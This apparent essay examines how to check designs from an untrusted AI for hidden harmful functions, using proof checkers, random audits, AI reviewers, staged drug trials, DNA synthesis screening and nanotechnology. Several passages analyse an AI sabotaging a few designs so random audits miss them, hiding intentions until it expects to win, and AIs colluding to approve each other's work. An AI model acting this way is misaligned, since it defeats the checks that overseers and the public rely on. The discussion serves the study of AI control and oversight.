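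Lean's developers responded with checkers that have their own correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote the first of these, con-leche, and proved that it accepts only consistent mathematics. Con-leche was one of the checkers that approved the Riemann proof, so Claude helped write both the proof and a program that checked it. But Lean's official kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof directly, so a cheating AI would have had to fool them too. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

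### Why a pump has no kernel

A checker can judge a formal proof from the proof alone, but cannot tell from a pump's drawings whether the pump will do harm, because that depends on the river, the rock and the people who use it. Before anybody can prove that a pump is harmless, someone has to define harm and describe the conditions in which the pump will operate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI with a proof that people can audit. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces the proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty.

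For the town's pump, the specification might require that no neighbour's well drop by more than half a metre in ten years. The world model would cover the rock, the rainfall and how much water people use. Showing that the pump meets the specification would then be a mathematical problem, and an untrusted AI could supply the proof.

But the people checking the pump would then have to vet the specification and the model, which is much harder than vetting the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have agreed on what the hypothesis means for more than 150 years, while nobody has an agreed definition of harm to a town. A specification that covers only the wells doesn't protect the fish in the river, and if the model leaves out a crack in the rock, the pump could dry up the wells even if the proof is correct.

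Omissions from a specification are also harder to notice. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem was false, so anyone who tried to prove it would have failed and eventually found out why. Leaving out the fish makes the specification weaker, and a weaker statement is easier to prove, so the proof would succeed with no sign that anything was missing.

Andrew Dickson made a broader criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more detailed models and measurements than people have, especially for threats involving biology or human behaviour. At best, he expected guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Supporters of guaranteed safety hope AI will help build better models. That might well work, but an AI with aims of its own could leave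 a flaw in its design out of the model.

The proposal still seems useful, because a world model is easier to test than a single strange design. Hydrologists can compare a groundwater model with past droughts and with wells unrelated to the pump. They can also reuse the model for the next hundred pumps, so the work of checking it is useful more than once. Engineers already use formal verification for some safety-critical jobs, such as train scheduling, where the rules are clear and the surroundings are fairly predictable. Formal verification is much less promising for an artefact that spreads or that people will use in ways nobody can list.

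The town could also monitor its wells and stop the pump if a reading differs from the model's prediction. This protects the town against mistakes in the model if the harm is slow and reversible.

### What the undecidability result rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appears to prove that no checker can work. Suppose a program called Harm could tell, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people. For any program *T*, we can write another that runs *T* in isolation and, if *T* finishes, then does something harmful.

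The new program harms people only if *T* finishes. Anybody could therefore find out whether *T* finishes by applying Harm to the new program, and could do the same with any other program in place of *T*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for all programs, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but the paper's title overstates the result. The proof shows that no single algorithm gives the right verdict on every possible program. It doesn't rule out a checker that can answer "don't know", and operators don't need a verdict on every program. They could accept only designs that come with a valid proof of safety and reject everything else, including some harmless designs.

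Mathematics is in the same position. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof, but software can routinely check a formal proof once someone has written it. Lean, for example, has checked a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but they think such restrictions are no use for containing a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and poverty. That is a reasonable point about verifying the AI itself, but its designs can be much simpler than it is. A pump isn't a general-purpose computer, whoever designed it, so the theorem doesn't apply unless the pump contains such a computer.

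They also concede that approximate methods remain, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero. Engineers routinely accept such error rates, and whether they should depends on how bad one error would be. The theorem also assumes an operation that harms humans without defining what counts as harm. In practice, defining harm is probably a bigger obstacle to checking a pump than undecidability.

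### Random audits

Where proof isn't available, operators can test a sample of an AI's answers, as Armstrong suggests. Suppose that each answer has the same independent chance *p* of being bad, and that a thorough test always reveals a bad one. The chance that 1,000 tested answers are all good is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. If the operators thoroughly test 1,000 answers and find nothing wrong, they can therefore be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than about 0.3 per cent.

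That rate still allows about 30 bad designs in 10,000. This would be a very good record for ordinary pumps, because the 30 towns would get a repair or a refund. It isn't good enough when a single bad design could do irreversible harm.

In that case, a useful guarantee takes very many tests. To have a 95 per cent chance that the next 10,000 designs are all good, the operators need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 195,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 584,000 tests without a failure, so they would do better to test all 10,000 designs.

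The calculation also treats bad designs as accidents. An AI that sabotages designs can decide how many to sabotage, and the fewer it sabotages, the less likely a random audit is to find any. The table assumes that operators audit 1,000 designs out of 10,000 and never miss a fault in a design they test.

| Sabotaged designs among 10,000 | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
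| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

An AI that needs only one success would have a 90 per cent chance of getting its design through. If the tests revealed a hidden function only half the time, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. The remaining risk of discovery might still deter it, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose.

A clean record may also be weak evidence about the designs that matter most. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI would seriously consider turning on its makers only once it expected to win, and that until then it could choose its visible outputs to deceive them. If so, a thousand good pump designs wouldn't show much about the AI's first design for something more powerful. It would make more sense to test every design whose failure would be irreversible and audit the rest at random.

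### Using AIs to check other AIs

Testing every important design takes a lot of expert labour, so operators will want help from other AIs. One method, Armstrong's, is to compare answers from separate AIs, but this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If two AIs each miss a kind of fault 10 per cent of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If they learned from the same data and overlook the same cases, both will still miss it 10 per cent of the time.

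In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi says that when an AI produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. The models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter, because their errors aren't independent.

Even checkers with independent errors offer less protection against someone who is looking for those errors. The bugs in Lean's kernel and in nanoda were unrelated, and an honest mistake would very rarely have triggered both, but the false Collatz proof did. According to de Moura, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug. An AI that knows the weaknesses of each of its checkers can look for a design that gets past them all.

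Yudkowsky has a more exotic worry, that sufficiently advanced AIs would cooperate against the people using them. In his example, one AI designs a nanosystem and another, with different aims, checks it. The designer commits to sharing its gains with any checker that approves the design. The checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, so the two never need to exchange a message. Drexler's view that such collusion is fragile seems more plausible for AIs that can't read each other's intentions so precisely. Yudkowsky himself says that AIs of human-level intelligence could not make this deal.

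Instead of comparing answers, operators can have one AI review another's work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues for this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a program, but if an AI points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, they can judge fairly easily whether the bug is real.

On the day that Alpöge released his proof, for example, another proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, a 940-page draft written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Reading 940 pages of new number theory without such help could easily take months.

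This kind of review is more reliable when it rejects a design than when it approves one. If a reviewer reports a fault, engineers can check the drawings for it, so they will soon stop trusting a reviewer that invents faults. If it reports nothing, they have no similar way to confirm that there are no faults. They could measure the reviewer's skill by planting known faults in old designs and counting how many it finds, but a reviewer could do well on that test and still deliberately let one particular design through.

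AI reviewers can also be biased without any plan to deceive. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to score their own summaries of news articles above other summaries that people judged equally good. Judging a summary is quite different from searching a design for hidden harm, so the result is only suggestive. But it is a reason not to let an AI review its own designs, or those of a close copy. It is also a reason to ask reviewers for specific faults instead of an overall grade, since engineers can check a specific fault themselves even if the reviewer is biased.

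## How far does the argument hold for biological designs?

Engineers can tell roughly what a pump will do from its drawings, but nobody can do the same with an organism's genome, its complete genetic text. Biology therefore looks like a good place to hide a function, and many published scenarios about dangerous designs involve a virus or made-to-order biological molecules.

There are also practical reasons why biology is the usual example. A biological design can be written as text, because DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The smallest viral genomes fit on two or three printed pages. Research laboratories routinely send such texts to synthesis suppliers, companies that make the molecules and post them back. This is easier than finding a foundry to make a new kind of pump. Some biological products also copy themselves, so a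 tiny amount can become a large amount without further help.

Biology seems to satisfy two of the premises about poison pills better than most engineering does, because people already make biological designs that they don't fully understand, and they may be unable to undo the result. The premise about foresight is more doubtful, because getting from a text to a working organism is hard, even for whoever wrote it.

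### From text to organism

A gene usually describes a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. AI is now very good at predicting these shapes, and some models can also start from a shape and find a chain that folds into it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, these models can design proteins that are quite unlike any known natural ones and still work when researchers test them.

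Predicting what a protein will do inside a living thing is harder, because that depends on all the other molecules it meets there. Whole genomes are even harder to predict. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* explains that genes interact in complicated ways and that a single change can stop an entire genome from working. A genome of 5,400 letters also has 4<sup>5,400</sup> possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits, which is far too many to check.

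Usually the only way to find out whether a new genome works is to buy or build the DNA, put it into cells and watch what happens. This takes skill, equipment and money.

Gaps in scientists' understanding of biology make a hidden function harder to find, because people can't read a genome and notice what is wrong with it. These gaps also make a hidden function harder to plant, because a contained AI depends on other people's experiments, which will mostly measure the effect those people asked for. An AI could avoid this problem by using only biology that scientists already understand well, but its examiners would then be more likely to recognise what it had done.

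*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes existing systems that combine AI design with automated construction and testing. An AI in such a system would get much faster feedback on its designs. It would also no longer be an oracle, because it would be running experiments instead of answering questions.

### The AI-designed bacterial viruses

The best public evidence about the size of this gap comes from Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. They used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. They posted the study in September 2025, and the journal *Science* published it in August 2026.

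According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the models generated thousands of candidates, from which the researchers chose nearly 300. They built 285 of these, and 16 produced viruses that could reproduce and kill bacteria, a success rate of 5.6 per cent among designs that had already been selected. Xinhua's account makes it fairly clear that the others did not work at all, although Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes the 16 as exceptionally good, which might suggest that many of the others worked less well.

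Some of the 16 beat ΦX174, the natural virus they were based on, in direct competition. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. This could be useful in medicine, since bacteria would find it harder to become resistant to a mixture than to one virus.

The novelty of the viruses is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages argues that the models mostly reworked a familiar virus, much as a language model might recite a famous poem with some of the words changed. The objection to the word "novel" is fair. ΦX174 is one of the best-studied viruses, and Hie names greater genetic novelty and better control over the outcome as the biggest open questions. Only 1 design in 18 worked when the model stayed close to a familiar virus, so the success rate is probably lower for designs that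 differ more from known viruses.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that no published study has yet shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, although the barriers between design and physical product are falling. The bacteriophage result is one reason to think those barriers are falling. An AI wrote whole genomes, and a few of them outperformed the natural version, which nobody had reported before.

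A success rate of 5.6 per cent is a small obstacle for people who can build hundreds of designs. If each design has the same independent chance of working, building 12 gives about an even chance that at least one works, and building 52 gives a 95 per cent chance.

The low success rate is more of an obstacle to a hidden function, because the same design has to do two things. If a hidden effect also worked 5.6 per cent of the time, independently of the requested effect, only about 1 design in 320 would do both. But people keep the designs that pass their tests, and among 16 working viruses about one, on average, would also have a working hidden effect. To achieve this, the AI would have had to put the hidden effect into all 285 designs without anyone noticing it in any of them, and it wouldn't know which one had succeeded. These figures are only illustrative, and a more capable AI would presumably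 do better on both counts.

### Rentosertib, a design tested in stages

Medicine has long handled products whose effects nobody can work out in advance by acting on a design in stages, with more people exposed at each one. One example is rentosertib, a drug found by AI that has now reached the last stage before approval. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. AI systems at Insilico Medicine picked out a protein that seemed to drive the scarring, then proposed molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested dozens of molecules before settling on one.

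After tests in cells and animals, a new drug enters Phase 1, in which a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take it. Doctors start with small doses, increase them gradually and watch for harm. They can detect common effects that appear quickly and learn how long the drug stays in the body, but they learn very little about whether it cures disease.

Phase 1 trials can go badly wrong. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of a dose that animals had tolerated. All six became dangerously ill within a day. They survived, and the trial ended there. The animal tests had missed the danger, but because the trial was so small, the mistake hurt six people instead of thousands.

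In Phase 2, doctors give the drug to patients to look for signs that it works and to choose a dose. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported a 12-week trial of rentosertib with 71 patients. Among the 18 who took 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air a patient could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres. Among the 17 who took a placebo, it fell by an average of 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the margins of error overlap. Some patients had to stop taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea, which were presumably unintended effects of the design.

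Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, generally for longer than earlier trials. It can show whether the benefit is real and reveal less common side effects. Insilico gave rentosertib to the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

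A trial's size limits what it can detect. The table shows the chance that at least one participant has a given side effect, in trials of roughly typical size for each phase.

| How common the side effect is | 50 people (Phase 1) | 300 people (Phase 2) | 3,000 people (a large Phase 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% | 95% |
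| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

These figures are optimistic, because doctors also have to realise that the drug is causing the side effect. In the Phase 2 trial of rentosertib, 54 patients took the drug, so the chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 100 was only 42 per cent. If that side effect was a cough, it would not have seemed unusual in a patient with scarred lungs.

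Trials also miss effects that appear long after treatment or in somebody else. Doctors began giving pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES in the 1940s. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and twenties. No Phase 3 trial lasts that long. Delayed effects matter less for rentosertib than they would for a vaccine given to healthy children, because many people with this lung disease die within about five years of diagnosis.

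Trials can reveal what is wrong with a drug without anyone having to guess it first. If a drug damages the liver, patients' blood tests will show this whether the damage was accidental or intended by an AI. Trials therefore protect people from both, as long as the effect is fairly common and begins fairly soon. An AI that meant harm could try to choose an effect that begins late, but it would need to predict, without any long-term tests of its own, what a molecule would do in human bodies years later. Human drug designers can't reliably predict what one will do in 12 weeks.

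### Products that copy themselves

Staged testing works only if the people running a trial control how many people it exposes. Rentosertib is an ordinary chemical, so it reaches only the people who swallow it. A virus that spreads could infect people outside its first trial, however small that trial was meant to be.

In 1995, Australian scientists were testing a virus that kills rabbits, under quarantine on an island off the southern coast, to help the government decide whether to release it. In October, before the government had decided, the virus reached the mainland, probably on insects, and killed millions of rabbits. The damage was limited because the virus infected only rabbits and many farmers wanted it released. The scientists understood the virus fairly well and weren't careless by the standards of the time, but after it escaped, the government could no longer choose to keep it contained.

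The argument about dangerous designs is much stronger for things that spread than for biology in general. A drug or an industrial enzyme can hurt people, but its makers can stop producing it. Bacteriophages fall in between. They copy themselves, but only in suitable bacteria, so researchers can learn a good deal about them in a closed laboratory. A series of gradually larger trials could not establish that a virus that spreads between people was harmless.

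### Synthesis screening and the US policy of November 2026

Before anyone can test a genetic design, somebody has to make the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this step as the key chokepoint for stopping misuse, because it is where a text becomes a physical thing. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.)

In synthesis screening, a supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. It also uses software to compare the requested sequence with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff investigate the order and decide whether to fill it.

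Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice in the United States. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations started working on ways to prevent misuse. The government's first guidance, issued in 2010, presented a voluntary best practice. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced within 90 days.

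The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, the policy applies to people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. They will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers the government recognises as following the rules.

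To qualify, a supplier must screen its orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also confirm customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The old framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, but the government will now verify the screening and publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

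A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The requirements are phased in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

Biosecurity experts have mostly welcomed the policy but criticized its limited coverage. The Chinese-language news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes several of them. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought the policy would make misuse harder, but objected that it applies only to researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it doesn't apply outside the US or cover machines that laboratories already own.

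Limiting the requirement to federally funded research leaves out quite a lot. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States receives no federal money. People who intend harm are also unlikely to seek federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing obliges them to, and those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

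NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners, all in a short time and "subject to the availability of funding". Endy isn't sure the money will arrive. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, since it isn't a law.

### Pending laws in the United States and Europe

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S. 3741, would close the largest of these gaps. It would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to people in the United States, whoever the buyer is and however the purchase is funded. The Commerce Department would have to write the rules within a year and review them at least every two years. Inspectors would test suppliers at random intervals. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.

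Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026. A related House bill, introduced on August 31 according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), is also in committee. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a combined version early in the next Congress.

A law making DNA synthesis screening compulsory has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to pass one. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. They have a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited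 one, because suppliers that screen now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

The United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance for suppliers and customers is voluntary. The European Union may end up with the strictest rules of the three. Its Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

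Most of the world has no such rules. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicising it, and the large Chinese supplier BGI has joined an industry group whose members commit to screening. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the market, and that rules covering every supplier that sells to them could make roughly half of all orders worldwide less risky. The policy of November 2026 covers only some of those buyers, so its direct effect will be smaller.

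### Why screening does less against hidden functions

People developed screening to prevent misuse, which they pictured as a customer with bad intentions ordering something that experts already know to be dangerous. Screening therefore checks customers for bad intentions and sequences for known dangers.

If a contained AI's design had a hidden function, the customer would still be an honest laboratory with a good reason for its order, so the check on customers would correctly find nothing wrong. The check on sequences would help only if the design resembled something on the list, and a harmful effect that nobody has seen before wouldn't be listed, whether the AI intended it or made a mistake.

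Screening still has some value for the operators of a contained AI. Software that recognises part of a known toxin will report it regardless of who put it there, and the supplier is independent of the AI and its developer. This kind of check would be most likely to catch an AI that relied on well-understood biology because it couldn't test anything else. But screening covers only nucleic acids, so an ordinary chemical such as rentosertib never goes through it.

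Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI could make purely list-based screening obsolete. The obvious improvement is to predict what a sequence does rather than check whether it resembles a listed one, and S. 3741 would direct NIST to research models for this and build prototypes. Such models would help against hidden functions as well as misuse. But they would have to solve the same problem that makes genomes hard to design, and a contained AI might be better at solving it than they are.

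Lists may cover most of the danger from present-day misuse. Hie argues that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, and he has made Evo 2 free for anyone to download. His team also left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins, praised that precaution in a commentary in *Science*, but they don't expect every developer to be so careful and want the law to require screening.

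Google DeepMind has tried another approach, marking AI designs so that suppliers can recognise them. Its SynthID Bio adjusts some of the amino acids in an AI-generated protein to form a watermark without spoiling what the protein does. A supplier with the right key can detect the watermark and compare it with what the customer said about the order. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, suppliers increasingly receive AI-made sequences that they can't confirm are safe. If only tools with good safeguards add the watermark, a sequence that carries it would probably be harmless.

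SynthID Bio is so far only a proof of concept, and NTI accepts that a watermark doesn't prevent deliberate misuse by itself. A watermark is also evidence of where a protein came from, not of what it does. Knowing the origin is reassuring if people trust the tool that designed the protein, but if it came from a contained AI they have reason to distrust, the watermark would be more useful as a warning to test the protein longer.

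## How far does the argument hold for nanotechnology?

Viruses show that something microscopic can copy itself and spread. Nobody has built the tiny machines that do the same in stories about nanotechnology, such as Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, and scientists have disagreed for decades about whether anybody could. Even if chemistry allows such machines, a contained AI might not get a design right without a long series of experiments, which people would have to run.

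### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Most of what people now call nanotechnology is the science of materials and devices measured in nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, about the width of four or five silicon atoms. Examples include the mineral particles in some sunscreens, the finest parts of computer chips, and designed proteins. Chemists have also folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice. These products raise much the same questions as other chemicals and drugs, and people can test them in much the same way.

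When Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, he meant machines that build things by moving reactive molecules to exact positions. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making foundation, record his view that the word now often refers to largely unrelated work in materials science. He calls his own proposal atomically precise manufacturing.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann put both meanings of nanotechnology on a four-level scale. The lowest level covers chemistry, new materials and biotechnology, and the highest is the rapid, large-scale production of atomically precise goods. They expect the more substantial risks at the highest level, which they place decades in the future. This is quite a concession, because Peterson and Drexler founded the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

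### Drexler's factories

In ordinary chemistry, people mix ingredients and the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed controlling where molecules react, a method called mechanosynthesis. A tool would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot until a bond formed, and pull away, leaving part of the molecule behind. A computer would direct many such steps to make a component such as a gear.

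Conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would join them into products big enough to see. The whole system, called a nanofactory, might fit on a desk and could build a copy of itself. If every nanofactory built one copy a day, one could become more than a billion in 30 days, as long as people kept supplying materials and power.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who hoped to build a nanofactory, describes a machine that needs electricity, cooling and a feedstock such as natural gas or acetylene. A nanofactory on a desk would be much easier to stop than a virus, because somebody could unplug it. The danger would come mainly from its products, which might include weapons or machines that could survive without the factory. Peterson and colleagues therefore worry more about deliberate abuse of advanced nanotechnology than about accidents.

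### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of this proposal was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute). He argued that the fingers would be too fat, because a reaction involves many atoms at once and there isn't room for a finger to hold each one. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

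Drexler and Smalley debated this in letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so a tool only has to bring the molecule to the right place. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, build precise structures without fingers.

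Smalley agreed that something like a ribosome or an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that these work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would use exact positioning instead of enzymes. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

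Smalley's first objection was weak, because it addressed a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. His last was much better, because a factory needs a wide range of reliable reactions and in 2003 nobody could tell how many there would be. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council reached a similar conclusion. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the reviewers could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of such systems, and recommended experiments.

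### What laboratories have built

In 1989, scientists at IBM spelled out the company's initials by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a very cold metal surface. Sliding atoms this way is easier than making strong chemical bonds in chosen places.

Most of the Nanofactory Collaboration's work was theoretical. By 2007 its members had analysed 65 sequences of reactions and nine tools for building diamond and related materials. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, then tried mechanosynthesis in the laboratory, but gave up on diamond after ten months. Individual atoms on a diamond surface are extremely hard to image, so his team couldn't tell whether a reaction had worked. They switched to silicon, where they used the tip of a microscope to flip pairs of atoms back and forth. As late as 2023 the field looked nearly dead, and nobody had put even a few carbon atoms in chosen places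 on diamond.

Nobody has done that yet, but a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has done something similar on silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes its method. A conventional scanning tunneling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface, and scientists often don't know exactly how the atoms at the tip are arranged. CBN's researchers instead stand tall molecules on a surface and move a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts both as a tip for viewing the chip and as a tool for changing it, and chemists know its structure because they designed it.

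With these tools, the company's researchers removed single hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 attempts. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then reported, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures...* (2026), that they had placed carbon atoms two at a time. They arranged 18 atoms in an X and made a chain of four by adding a second pair to one already in place. Their most elaborate pattern had eight carbon atoms and took four steps, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. All four steps would therefore succeed in about 70 per cent of attempts at the whole sequence.

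Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less reliable. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, and it did so in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. When one attempt left a stray atom on the surface, they removed it.

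These results answer Smalley's objection about sticky fingers, at least for a few reactions. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in a cryonics publication, concludes that they give Drexler substantial support. The publication's readers have an interest in that conclusion because they hope tiny machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it seems fair. However, very few reactions are reliable so far. The company can remove hydrogen or silicon and add carbon in pairs. It works in a near-perfect vacuum, usually at −269°C, and needs a fresh tool for each transfer.

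Current techniques are still very far from producing a self-copying machine. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a medical robot a thousandth of a millimetre across might contain many billions of atoms. A single tool making one transfer a second, with two atoms in each transfer, would take nearly 16 years to place one billion. Drexler expects rates of a million transfers a second, which would shorten this to about eight minutes, but nobody has come close to that.

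Reliability would have to improve just as dramatically. The table shows the chance of completing a structure without a mistake, assuming each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 99.9999% | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 37% |

Builders who can find and repair mistakes as they go don't need such high rates, and CBN's researchers have begun to do this. But they inspect their work with a microscope after each step, and a factory that made a million transfers a second would need a much faster way to check them.

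### Could an AI skip the experiments?

An AI might design a self-copying machine long before people could do so alone. It matters a great deal for containment whether the AI could hand over a complete design that worked the first time. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it couldn't, given what people know today. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time only because others have already studied every component on it, and nobody has studied the components of a nanomachine nearly as well.

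In reply to the essay, Yudkowsky argued that this style of thinking would also have ruled out predicting how proteins fold. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to be able to do so. By 2020, AlphaFold 2, an AI far short of superintelligence, was predicting the shapes of most natural proteins quite accurately. Yudkowsky had made only the weaker claim that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins it had chosen for being predictable.

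This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about what an AI can't work out. It is weaker evidence that an AI could do without measurements, because AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining. The success rates from CBN are based on fewer than 1,000 attempts. According to the essay, proteins are also easier to predict because they consist of a few simple building blocks.

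Those on Yudkowsky's side expect a much better reasoner to need far less data. In their view, people have to keep checking their ideas against the world because they make so many mistakes in long chains of reasoning. An AI that made very few could combine thousands of weak clues from published experiments. The essay argues that those experiments probably don't contain the clues. It compares the problem to particle physics, where nobody could have worked out what happens at very high energies from everyday measurements, so physicists had to build accelerators.

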